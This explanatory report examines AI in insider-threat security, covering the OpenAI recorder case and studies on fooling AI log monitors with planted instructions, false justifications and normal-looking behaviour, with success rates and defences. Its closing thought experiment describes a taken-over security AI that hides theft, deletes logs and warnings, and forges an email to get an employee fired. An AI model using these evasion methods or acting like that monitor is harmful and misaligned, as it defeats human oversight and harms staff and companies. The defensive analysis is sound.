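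In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an AI agent to show him everyone's salary. The agent has access for its administrative work, so it answers. He doesn't need a jailbreak or a prompt injection, though either could help him if the agent refused. Developers generally don't train models to question whether a person has the authority to give an instruction, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

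The usual remedy is to make the deputy act with the permissions of whoever is asking. Google's safe proxies work this way, so an attacker who takes one over doesn't automatically gain high privileges. However, trust displacement is meant to let the AI do things the employee has no permission to do, so it can't simply copy this remedy.

A company could instead separate the right to request a task from the access needed to do it. Suppose the web team is allowed to request restarts of server 12. When a member asks for one, ordinary software checks that right and gives the AI a permission that covers only restarting server 12 and expires after ten minutes. If the employee then persuades the AI to try to open the payroll, the attempt fails because the AI has no access to it either.

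*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) argues for the same principle in systems where one AI agent serves several customers. A language model can't reliably tell instructions from data, so the system's security shouldn't depend on the model making the right decision.

The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which permissions each request needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that this is hard for a language model because it can do so many jobs. In practice, agents usually have access to all their tools all the time. With tight limits, an AI administrator would be little more flexible than Google's fixed tools. Loose limits would let it handle unexpected problems, but would also give an insider more to gain by misleading it. A sensible compromise is to keep the AI's permissions narrow and send unusual requests to a person, if there are few enough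 for that person to read carefully.

### Whether employees would accept it

The commenter who had managed permissions thought the hardest part was working out how people could do their jobs with less access. For example, a support clerk may search the whole customer database to answer questions about deliveries. An AI that based her permissions on her past activity would let her keep searching all of it. A better design would show her one order at a time, after the customer gives the order number. An AI could suggest and build this, but a manager would have to change how she works.

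Employees who resist losing access sometimes have good reasons. Google's engineers used direct access to investigate faults, learn how the systems worked, and recover from disasters when other tools failed. Google removed this access in stages and kept an emergency route.

Still, companies accept some delay for safety. A commenter on *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* observed that developers would deliver features faster with full control of live systems, yet most software companies don't give it to them. Another commenter thought this was mainly because companies fear a junior developer's mistake, and less because they fear malice. Employees worry about accidents too, so limits on access may be easier to introduce as protection against accidents than as protection against employees.

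The commenter who had managed permissions also hoped that speed would win employees over. This seems likely for unfamiliar tasks and tasks that now require waiting for approval, but less likely for an expert who can type a short command in two seconds, or who is investigating a fault and chooses each command after seeing the result of the last. Fixed rules could remove some of the delay. The financial company Brex screens its AI agents' requests with rules drawn from their past behaviour, and in one case fewer than 3% of requests needed a language model's judgement, according to Brex's *CrabTrap*, though employees' requests are probably less predictable than those of AI agents.

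Speed would make employees willing to use the AI, but it wouldn't make them give up their old access. They may want to keep it in case the AI fails, and a busy company may find it easier to agree. The company would then have an AI with an administrator's powers as well as all the employees who already had them, which is worse for security than having no AI administrator. The company benefits only if it withdraws the old access once employees no longer need it.

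## What has happened when companies used AI against their own insiders?

Most of the tests described so far used simulated employees or staged attacks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has reportedly used AI to investigate its real staff, to trace leaks to the press and to find out who hid a recording device in a conference room. In both cases OpenAI used the AI after someone had noticed a problem, so these cases are weak evidence that AI can spot an insider nobody suspects.

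### Tracing leaks to the press

In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT to look for employees who leaked information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the team gives the tool the text of news articles about the company's internal affairs. The tool then reportedly searches internal documents, email and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, for files and channels that contain the published information, and shows who had access to them.

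Suppose an article reveals that a company has moved a product launch from March to June and mentions the product's internal nickname. The new date appears only in a planning file that 60 people can open, and the nickname only in a chat channel with 200 members. If a dozen people had access to both, the leaker is probably one of them. A keyword search could find some leaked details in company records, but it can miss those that journalists have paraphrased. A language model can recognise that "delayed until the summer" in an article and "ship date now 15/6" in a message mean the same thing.

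The dozen names don't prove that any of those people leaked the information. One of them may have mentioned the launch to a colleague who is on neither list, and the colleague may have told the journalist. The method is also much less useful for widely shared information, since a file that 3,000 people can open produces 3,000 names. It needs a published text to start from, so it doesn't help against a thief who sells documents privately. Some leaks may also be lawful whistleblowing, which limits what an employer may do with the names.

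The report relies on one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The Decoder said it was unclear whether OpenAI had caught anyone this way, and nobody outside the company seems to know how this version of ChatGPT differs from others. One clue is an internal AI agent that OpenAI's engineers had recently presented, which lets employees analyse data by asking questions in plain language and draws on Slack messages and Google Docs. There is no way to judge how accurate the leak-tracing tool is without a confirmed case of it catching a leaker or a count of the employees it wrongly put under suspicion.

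### The recorder behind the television

Much more is public about the recording device, although most of it comes from prosecutors. On 13 October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty.

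The device was in an executive conference room in San Francisco, where meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The engineer was not authorised to enter the room or join those meetings. The sequence below is based on the release, the complaint as described in The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI* and CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, and a later court filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

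| Date in 2026 | Event, according to prosecutors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout September | The engineer recorded dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI | Audio files on his personal computer |
| Before 28 September | He asked a workplace tool about buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of executives | Records of his queries |
| 24–30 September | An account linked to his wife asked a chatbot how to build, hide and remotely access an audio recorder | Records of the prompts |
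| About 28 September | He plugged a recorder into the back of the television | OpenAI's estimate of the date, but no footage |
| 30 September | OpenAI staff found the recorder | The recorder itself |
| 5 October | He entered the room and looked behind the television | Footage from a newly installed camera |
| About 5 October | He left a bag in another room, with a similar recorder, his wallet and his identification inside | OpenAI staff opened the bag |

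The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated because of its encryption and audio-monitoring features. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*, the hardware was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a model that Amazon sells for $24. OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card.

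### How OpenAI identified a suspect

After the arrest, OpenAI said, "We used our models to understand the device and where it had come from." According to the statement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), this work identified an employee who had planted the device a few days earlier. OpenAI also presented the case as an example of AI helping against sophisticated security threats.

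No published account credits AI with finding the recorder, which was behind a television. The Justice Department says only that staff discovered it. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* says they found it during a security sweep, a physical search for hidden devices, but doesn't explain what prompted the sweep.

Cameras provided some of the most direct evidence. The room had none when someone installed the recorder, but other cameras in the office had filmed the engineer near the room nearly a dozen times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and within days it had the footage of him looking behind the television. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes the footage from 5 October as showing him planting the device. He can't have been planting the first recorder then,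 because staff had found it five days earlier.

OpenAI's investigation was better than Google's in one respect. OpenAI watched the room with a camera, which didn't require a language model, and gathered more evidence before it fired its engineer. Google questioned Ding in December 2023 but searched his network history only after he had resigned.

The query records show what the engineer allegedly wanted to know, and the chatbot records connect an account to the recorder. According to the complaint, the account in his wife's name sent prompts between 27 and 28 September that mentioned the recorder's MAC address, a code that identifies a device on a network. Prosecutors say this account shared several identifiers with his own. The address is much stronger evidence than a general question about microphones, because it is supposed to be unique to one device.

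AI may have helped to connect these records. For example, a model could have examined the recorder's hardware and software, found its MAC address and suggested which logs to search. Searching the logs for that address would need only a simple text search, not AI. The complaint doesn't name the chatbot, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI had the prompts in its own records or investigators obtained them from another company.

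In Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, cybersecurity adviser Adam Pilton said that a human had done the "key investigative work" and that AI might have played a supporting role. He also said that AI companies "never miss an opportunity for marketing". Pilton spoke as an outsider and cited no evidence from inside the investigation. Tom's Guide noted that OpenAI hasn't claimed that AI identified the suspect independently, so the disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest.

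OpenAI's statement doesn't give the date when its models pointed to the engineer. If they did so before 5 October, the security team may have used the result to decide whom to watch. If they did so afterwards, the team already had footage of him and a bag containing his wallet beside a second recorder, and would hardly have needed the models. OpenAI didn't respond when the Los Angeles Times asked for more information. Its claim is plausible, but it isn't enough to estimate how well AI identifies insiders.

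If the allegations are true, AI also helped the insider, probably at least as much as it helped the company. A chatbot answered questions about building the recorder, and prosecutors say he had AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, filed by date and renamed by topic. Someone with hundreds of audio files would once have had to listen to them all to find the valuable parts.

### What the court has heard

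The charge carries up to five years in prison and covers only the recording. Prosecutors haven't charged the engineer with espionage or stealing trade secrets, but in October they said more serious charges might follow. According to The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they suggested he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They have also stressed his frequent messages to a member of the Saudi royal family, who was trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia.

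His lawyers deny that he was stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. They say he has no special or covert ties to its government and gave investigators access to his phone. Prosecutors found several electronic devices at his home, but his lawyers told the court that these monitor heat, water use and the cat's litter box, Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. Officials have called the case a threat to national security. The defence points out that he is charged under a recording law and isn't accused in the charge of acting as a foreign agent.

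The prosecution's statements have varied. In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 23 November they told the court about the September recordings and said many of them contained discussions of possible trade secrets. At a hearing the next day they said one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings.

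Magistrate Judge Alex Tse had kept him in custody since October as a flight risk. At that hearing on 24 November, Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody because of his Saudi connections, and the court set a 3 December hearing on their request. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

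### Whether continuous monitoring could have caught it

The published accounts don't mention any alarm set off by the engineer's queries to the workplace tool. OpenAI had reason to mention one, because it used the case to advertise what AI can do for security, and an early warning would have been a much better advertisement than an identification after the fact. It may still have kept an alarm secret, since companies have good reason to hide how they detect insiders.

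If prosecutors are right about the dates of the September recordings, the engineer had been recording for weeks before anyone at the company noticed. OpenAI estimates that the recorder had been behind the television for only two days, so it can't have made the September recordings from that spot. An AI that helps only after a discovery would not have shortened the delay.

A monitoring AI probably wouldn't have flagged any single query, because employees ask about meeting rooms every day. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and in a given month one in five asks about rooms, one in 50 asks where executives work and one in 50 appears repeatedly on camera near a restricted room. If these were independent, an average of only 0.4 innocent employees would do all three. The actual number would be higher, because someone whose desk is beside the executives' offices would pass the cameras daily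 and might well ask about nearby rooms. The combination is still a better reason to investigate than any single query, but to notice it the company would have to combine camera footage of its staff with what they type, which is far more intrusive than checking commands.

Some of the alleged queries were more unusual. A court filing said the engineer had used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. He also allegedly asked which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Google's Facade is meant for cases like this, as it compares the files each employee opens with those their colleagues open.

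An AI search tool can make such comparisons harder. If the tool opens 40 documents to answer an employee's question, the file server may log 40 accesses by the tool and none by the employee. To monitor people who use such tools, a company has to record who asked each question and which files were used in the answer.

Any monitor that reads company logs would have missed much of the alleged conduct. Recording a room with a microphone doesn't involve opening any company files. The chatbot account was in his wife's name, and prosecutors say he kept the recordings on a personal computer and apparently uploaded some to Dropbox. An upload from a home connection would not appear in the office network's logs. If the recorder had joined the office Wi-Fi, the network's records would have included its MAC address, which might have exposed it. The chatbot prompts included questions about Wi-Fi, but it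 is unclear whether the device ever connected.

OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about its files, but conversations in an executive meeting can also contain valuable information.

### What former employees said about OpenAI's security

According to the Reuters report, several former employees weren't surprised by the discovery. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that staff had been raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote publicly that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

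Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search through that much material. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain the model weights. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five confirmed this.

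Three of the people said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified. OpenAI says it now does. These are recollections from unnamed people, some of whom may have left on bad terms, but an outside test supports part of what they said. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. The accounts let the researchers read what employees could read.

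In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had also extended AI monitoring to its own AI agents, according to Business Today, although the results are self-reported.

DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers interviewed about the recorder concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, but this rule didn't physically keep others out, and footage from 5 October shows the engineer inside. Tighter limits on access to documents would have done more to restrict what he could learn from the AI tool about executives' travel and meetings. They would also help OpenAI trace leaks to the press, because fewer people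 could have opened a leaked file.

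## Can an insider trick the AI that is watching?

Prosecutors say the engineer in the OpenAI case kept his recordings on a personal computer, out of reach of any company monitor. An insider who wants files from company systems can't avoid the logs as easily. But he may be able to mislead the AI that reads them, because he wrote much of the text it reads about him.

### Why a monitoring AI is exposed

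The monitor reads an engineer's commands, scripts, file names and notes on code changes in his own words. Security teams have a similar problem with outside attackers, who write much of what the teams' AI agents read, as Seymour points out in *Poisoning the SOC*, a conference poster from the software company Salesforce. For example, if someone tries to log in with a made-up username, the log records what he typed.

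A language model receives its instructions and the logs as one stretch of text. The company can put markers around the logs and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. The model usually does, but nothing in its design guarantees it. Ordinary software doesn't have this weakness. A rule that blocks uploads over 100 megabytes compares the file's size with that limit, so no wording in the file's name can change the result.

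Suppose an engineer wants to copy a customer database to his own server. He might plant an instruction in text the AI monitor reads, telling it to ignore the transfer, and the monitor might follow it. He might instead attach a note claiming that the transfer is part of an approved move to a new supplier. If the monitor treats the note as true, it is still following the company's instructions but reaches the wrong conclusion. Or he might take a few records a day while doing work that involves the database, so that the logs contain nothing false or unusual. A defence that stops one of these tricks may not stop the others.

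### Planted instructions

Crude instructions to overlook an attack now rarely work. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added such instructions to 120 malicious log entries, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, labelled none of the entries harmless. The researchers' simulated model, based on earlier studies, had predicted that 92% would be labelled harmless.

Models differ widely in how easily they are tricked, though. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs that AI agents read while fixing faults. Agents using Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted commands in 86.2% of trials, while those using Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. When Shah told the agents not to make any fixes, most models stopped running the commands altogether, but Llama still ran them 30% of the time.

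These tests used fixed attacks, so they give little evidence about an attacker who changes his approach when it fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences highlight or repeat the user's real request so that the model keeps to it. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, and adapted attacks more than 95% of the time.

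Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, which an intelligence service is more likely to have than a disgruntled clerk. But people without such resources also succeed sometimes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to plant instructions that AI agents would follow without revealing that anything was wrong. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. The competitors could see the whole conversation, including the model's responses, which an insider usually can't.

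### False justifications

False justifications are harder to resist, because a monitor has to consider explanations. Otherwise it would flag every large backup as theft.

Three studies tested whether false justifications work when the attacker can't see the monitor's instructions. Pandey and Bhujang added false claims of authority to malicious log entries. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added text to malware describing it as part of a genuine security product. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company of 200 people whose attackers included insiders abusing their privileges. In the simulation, an AI model wrote the false justifications and revised them when the monitoring model rejected them.

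| Study | Monitoring model | Attempts per attack | Judged harmless, no added defence | Judged harmless, with added defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 68% | 15% to 33% |
| Choi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 83% | 43% |
| Canale | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Up to 8 | 56% | 30% |
| Canale | Gemini 4 | Up to 4 | 17% | 8% |

Choi and colleagues defended the model by telling it to distrust whatever a file claims about itself. Pandey and Bhujang gave a similar warning, and in some tests also filtered suspicious words or restricted the model to fixed answers. Canale used fixed rules to limit which alerts the model could dismiss. All these defences helped, but none stopped the attacks completely.

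A model that ignores planted instructions can still be misled by a false description. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed none of the direct instructions that Choi and colleagues planted in 35 malicious files, but in the main test it called 30 of the 35 harmless after reading a false description of the file. The description worked best when it explained each suspicious feature, while a general claim that the file was harmless succeeded only 40% of the time. This is a problem for monitoring insiders, because an employee knows his own job and can probably invent an explanation that fits it.

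Some newer models did much better. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 didn't call any of the 35 files harmless. But GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of them as less than malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 that way, which could push a file down an analyst's queue. The attack caused only some of these lower ratings, because GPT-5.5 Pro had given them to at least nine of its 25 files before anyone altered them.

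Canale's test is the closest to employee monitoring, but its Gemini 4 result is based on about 24 attacks, four of which fooled the model. Flash-Lite wrongly dismissed 19 of 46 attacks even before anyone tried to trick it, and about 15 more when given false justifications. A company that worries only about clever insiders may overlook how many attacks its monitor would miss without any trickery.

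### Behaviour that looks normal

An insider can also make his behaviour look ordinary, without making any false statements. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker watched a cloud user for 72 hours and then copied that user's working hours, country and pace. The monitor caught 83.9% of these attacks. All 45 it missed came in the first seven days of a user's records, before it had learned what was normal for that person. New employees would be a weak point for the same reason, and so might people who have just changed jobs within a company.

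*Whetstones* (2026) tested an attacking program that adjusts its behaviour to avoid detection. Its timing came much closer to the timing of normal activity, with the difference falling from 1.05 to 0.54 on a measure where 0 means no difference. It was much worse at imitating which programs people normally use, because it would have had to run many tools it didn't need. An employee doesn't have this problem, since he uses the normal tools every day.

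Burying an attack in harmless activity seems to work poorly against some newer monitors. In *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025), researchers added 4,000 fake events to recorded activity from a network under attack. The AI-aided monitor then found 14 malicious items, down from 15, and its false alarms rose from none to three. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable results against the same kind of trick. Its monitor learns what each user or program normally does, so adding activity that doesn't fit raises more suspicion.

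In both tests, the malicious steps were still in the records. A thief like Ding, who takes files that his job lets him open, leaves much less evidence. The clearest signs are where the files go and how many he takes, and a patient thief can keep the number low. But taking fewer files each day makes the theft last longer, which gives the company more time to notice.

Ferrel (2026), in *HBEE*, simulated a company in which a language model played all 100 employees, one of them a spy. When Ferrel told the spy to be cautious and unremarkable, colleagues suspected the spy less than they suspected a randomly chosen innocent employee. No colleagues suspected the median spy, while two suspected the median innocent employee. But the caution made no detectable difference to the spy's rank on an automated behaviour score. Communication in the simulation was much more evenly spread than in a real company,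 and Ferrel doesn't claim that the result would hold in one. Still, the result is a reason not to let a monitor rely heavily on colleagues' suspicions.

### Catching the insider at the first attempt

In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, Shlegeris called jailbreaks a crucial problem but thought a company could cope with them if it fired an insider after his first failed attempt.

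The company keeps most of this advantage even if it catches only some of his failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of his attempts succeed and the company catches him after half of his failures. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of success and a 49.5% chance of getting him caught. Otherwise he can try again. His chance of succeeding before the company catches him is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.495) ≈ 2%

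With 100 free attempts, his chance would be 63%, as in the earlier example.

The result depends on how many failures the company recognises. If it catches him after only one failure in ten, his chance rises from 2% to about 9%. Failures are easier to recognise for some tricks than for others. People rarely have an innocent reason to put an instruction to the monitor in a file name, so a failed attempt is good evidence of bad intent. A wrong explanation for a transfer may be an honest mistake. A failed attempt to look normal may leave only a slightly unusual day in the records, and no company can fire everyone who has one. Shlegeris's reply is therefore most convincing for planted instructions, which current models already resist fairly well.

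Canale's results complicate the argument further. Against Flash-Lite, the attacker's success rate rose from 22% after one attempt to 56% after eight, so limiting him to one attempt would have cut it by more than half. Against Gemini 4, every success came on the first attempt, even though the attacker had three more rounds, so dismissing the insider after his first failure wouldn't have prevented any of them. If this holds for other strong models, the important question is how well an insider can prepare for one attempt.

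### Practising at home

Shlegeris acknowledged that an insider can prepare on public models without his employer knowing, and that a spy's government could do the research for him. A commenter on the post objected that a company's insiders are the people most likely to know which attacks would work on its AI.

In the same invented example, suppose practice raises the insider's success rate to 50% per attempt and the company still catches him after half of his failures. Each attempt then has a 25% chance of getting him caught, so he succeeds before being caught about 67% of the time (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25)). Even if the company caught him after every failure, he would have a 50% chance of succeeding. Practice can therefore cancel most of the benefit of catching people quickly.

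Whether it could raise his success rate that much depends on how well an attack developed on one model works on another. In the public competition, attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) similarly found that, on average, 82.5% of the tasks on which an attack had hijacked GPT-5 were also vulnerable on other models. The figure for DeepSeek-R1, which was easier to fool, was 39.1%. A company that uses a weaker model than the best public ones is therefore more exposed, because an insider can practise on a model that is harder to fool than the real monitor.

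An attacker can also automate the practice. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that a model trained to attack one leading AI model also succeeded against others it hadn't trained against, while a standard fixed attack almost never worked.

*CounterSteer* (2026) reports more encouraging results for defenders. It took attacks developed against other models and replayed them on a new one, where only about 7% succeeded. Removing the new model's protective instructions raised this to about 25%. The attacks included some that had not beaten the most robust models, which may partly explain why these results are more encouraging. If an insider's attempts succeeded 7% of the time and the company caught half of the failed ones, he would succeed before being caught about 13% of the time. That is far below 67%, but still high for a theft of model weights.

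Most of these experiments involved planting instructions for AI agents that carry out tasks, so the rates they found may not hold for a monitor that judges people. An insider at home also can't fully reproduce his employer's system. He may not know which other records the monitor will compare with his story, or which colleague will review an alarm.

### Whether secrecy helps

A company can make an insider's practice less useful by keeping its monitor's model and instructions secret. The *CounterSteer* results suggest that this would stop some attacks, since most of those developed on other models failed. Secrecy would help less against false justifications, since many of the attackers in the table succeeded even though none could see the monitor's instructions.

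Insiders are also unusually well placed to learn such secrets. Someone at the company chose the model and wrote its instructions, and others maintain it. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, as security researchers have long done. A company can assume the same when it tests its monitor and still keep the details private.

Hiding the monitor's decisions may be more useful. Canale's attacker improved its stories against Flash-Lite by seeing only whether the monitor had accepted them. aegish, the prototype shell that checks commands, gives its user a verdict and a reason each time, which would help an insider practise at work. Shlegeris's version gives less feedback because it flags mildly suspicious commands silently, though an insider whose command is blocked will always know that something went wrong. If decisions are hidden, however, honest employees won't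 find out which of their habits cause alarms, so they will keep causing them.

### Withholding what the suspect wrote

Shlegeris suggested hiding from the monitor any text that the suspect could have used to trick it. For example, an AI investigating an unusual transfer might need to see only the transfer's size, time and destination. Anthropic uses a similar precaution in Claude Code's auto mode, where the model that approves actions doesn't see the agent's explanations for them.

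This is a strong defence against planted instructions and false justifications, but it can also remove evidence. A command checker has to read the command to do its job. Software can delete comments from a script and replace file names with numbers, but the monitor may then be unable to tell payroll records from holiday photos. In the earlier example of a large transfer at night, the AI recognised a backup partly by reading the program's code, which an insider might have edited.

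The company can still provide context from records that the suspect doesn't control. When Canale removed some of this context, the tables that link accounts and devices to people, the share of attacks that reached analysts through Flash-Lite fell from 30% to 21%.

Choi and colleagues recommend separating claims from verified facts. If an engineer writes in a note that a manager approved a transfer, ordinary software could check whether the approval exists and pass the result to the model. This loses less evidence than deleting the note. But it works only for claims that can be checked against a record, and it doesn't help if the insider tricked the manager into approving the transfer.

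### Detecting the tricks themselves

A company could use another AI model to look for jailbreaks in what the monitor reads. Shlegeris said he wouldn't be surprised if a detector for a jailbroken model worked well enough here. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's detectors for chatbots. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they made a chatbot much harder to jailbreak during thousands of hours of human testing, although the testers found some weaknesses. The prototype refused harmless requests too often to be practical, but a later version refused far fewer.

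The standard for success in such tests differs from what an employer needs. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), testers looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, but an insider may need to get past the monitor only once. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) reports that attackers could completely evade some other detectors, which look for prompt injection, with hidden instructions that still worked.

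Adding a detector shouldn't make the monitor miss more attacks if the detector can only raise alarms. It will raise more false alarms, and security staff will probably trigger many of them because they handle text from real attacks. A detector trained to find instructions will probably overlook a false justification, which may read like any other work note.

### Fixed rules beside the model

Fixed rules can limit the damage a fooled model does. In Canale's full system, ordinary software first scores the risk of each alert and sends the riskiest ones to people without using the model. The model can dismiss the rest only when it reports high confidence. Of the 127 attacks the system detected, 102 reached people regardless of the model's output.

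Canale then had an attacking model try to hide seven of the attacks that did depend on the monitor's decision, but it failed each time. It fooled Gemini 4 twice, but both times another alert about the same attack still reached people. Seven attempts are too few to show that the system is safe. Even if each attempt had a one-in-four chance of working, there would be about a 13% chance that all seven failed. In three later simulations, the monitoring model made four attacks disappear from the analysts' queue without anyone trying to trick it.

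The limits on what Gemini 4 could dismiss kept it from dismissing four attacks, but added 2.5 false alarms a day. This trade-off seems worthwhile, but the simulated company had only 200 people and an unrealistically large number of attacks. Rules also work best against attacks that someone anticipated. The full system detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been adjusted for and 17% of other types. An insider who knows the rules can choose an attack the rules don't cover.

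### Using different models

If a company uses several models from different developers and investigates any file that at least one of them flags, an insider may have to fool all of them. In the main test by Choi and colleagues, this approach would have led the company to examine every file, because Gemini called 30 of the files harmless but GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of them harmless.

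How a company combines the verdicts of several models greatly affects how easily an insider can trick them. Suppose an insider can fool each of two models 10% of the time, independently. If either model can raise an alarm alone, he has to fool both and succeeds 1% of the time. If both must agree to raise an alarm, he has to fool only one and succeeds 19% of the time. Requiring agreement therefore reduces false alarms compared with using one model, but makes the monitor easier to trick. Accepting an alarm from either model makes it harder to trick, but can nearly double the number of false alarms.

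In practice, the two models wouldn't fail independently, and even very different kinds of software can share weaknesses. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) found that network traffic disguised to fool other classifiers could also fool language models, although the effect varied a lot between datasets.

### Human review

People can check things that aren't in the logs, but they are slow. In Canale's simulation, a system in which a person reviewed every alert stopped 32 attacks, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes and 76 reviews a day. A system that acted automatically on the model's verdicts stopped 17, with a median delay of 8.9 minutes and six reviews a day. A thief can copy a lot of data in the extra 20 minutes, so a company might have software pause the riskiest transfers until someone has looked at them.

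An insider may also be able to mislead the reviewer through the AI's summary. Pandey and Bhujang found summaries much easier to manipulate than simple verdicts. Text that imitated the log's formatting distorted 96% of GPT-4o mini's summaries when there were no defences, and 27% to 75% with them, depending on the defence. The summaries often left out the attack or played it down without calling it harmless, so software that checked only for wrong verdicts wouldn't have detected the distortion.

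Reviewers therefore need the original log entries as well as the summary, even though the entries take longer to read, and they need time to check the insider's story with other people. For example, a reviewer can phone the manager who supposedly approved a transfer. If the manager has never heard of the transfer, the engineer's note won't help, however well written it is.

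## What if the watching AI is itself misaligned or taken over?

A monitor that is misaligned or taken over by an attacker could let a theft pass without raising an alarm. Without an alarm, people might have no reason to phone a manager and check a false story. In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, Shlegeris set this risk aside by assuming a trusted model.

### Too weak to help or too strong to trust

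One commenter on the post thought this assumption led to a dilemma. A model that understands a company well enough to protect it from a state's spies may also be able to deceive the company, while a model too weak to deceive anyone may be too weak to catch the spies. The scheme needs a model between the two, and the commenter wanted a description of what it could do, so that readers could judge whether anyone was likely to build it.

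The reply that GPT-4 was already somewhat useful for flagging suspicious actions has held up for simple jobs such as checking single commands. But weaker models are often easier to fool with false justifications, so a company that picks an old model because it seems too simple to plot against anyone may make it easier for human insiders to deceive the monitor. Shlegeris wondered whether his methods would work if no later model proved more trustworthy than those of 2024, and left the question to future research.

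The dilemma also conflates a model's abilities with the powers the company gives it. A brilliant model that can only read logs and send alarms has few ways to harm the company, far fewer than a much weaker model that can delete files and change permissions. A security team can decide which powers to give its monitor, even though it can't decide how capable the best models will be.

### What a captured security system could do

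Another commenter argued that handing security over to AI could make a company less safe, because attackers can turn security measures against the people they protect. For example, many services let users reset a password with a code sent to their phone. A thief who takes over the phone number can use that code to lock the real owner out. A security AI would be a much more valuable target, and the more it controlled, the more an attacker would gain by taking it over. Intelligence services already go after system administrators for the same reason.

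The commenter imagined an insider subverting an honest model with a single message. The AI then gives him more access, removes his actions from the logs and plants hidden instructions in the company's other AI models. It deletes colleagues' messages about the attack on the grounds that they are confidential. When an employee comes close to discovering what happened, the company fires her for leaking secrets, based on an email the AI forged. Models that nobody has tampered with make this worse by treating any attempt to get around the security AI as an insider attack.

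This was a thought experiment, and each step requires a particular power.

| What the AI does | The power it needs | Does monitoring require this power? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the insider's theft | Deciding which actions reach a person | Usually |
| Gives him more access | Changing permissions | No |
| Removes his actions from the logs | Editing or deleting logs | No |
| Deletes colleagues' warnings | Control of email and chat | No |
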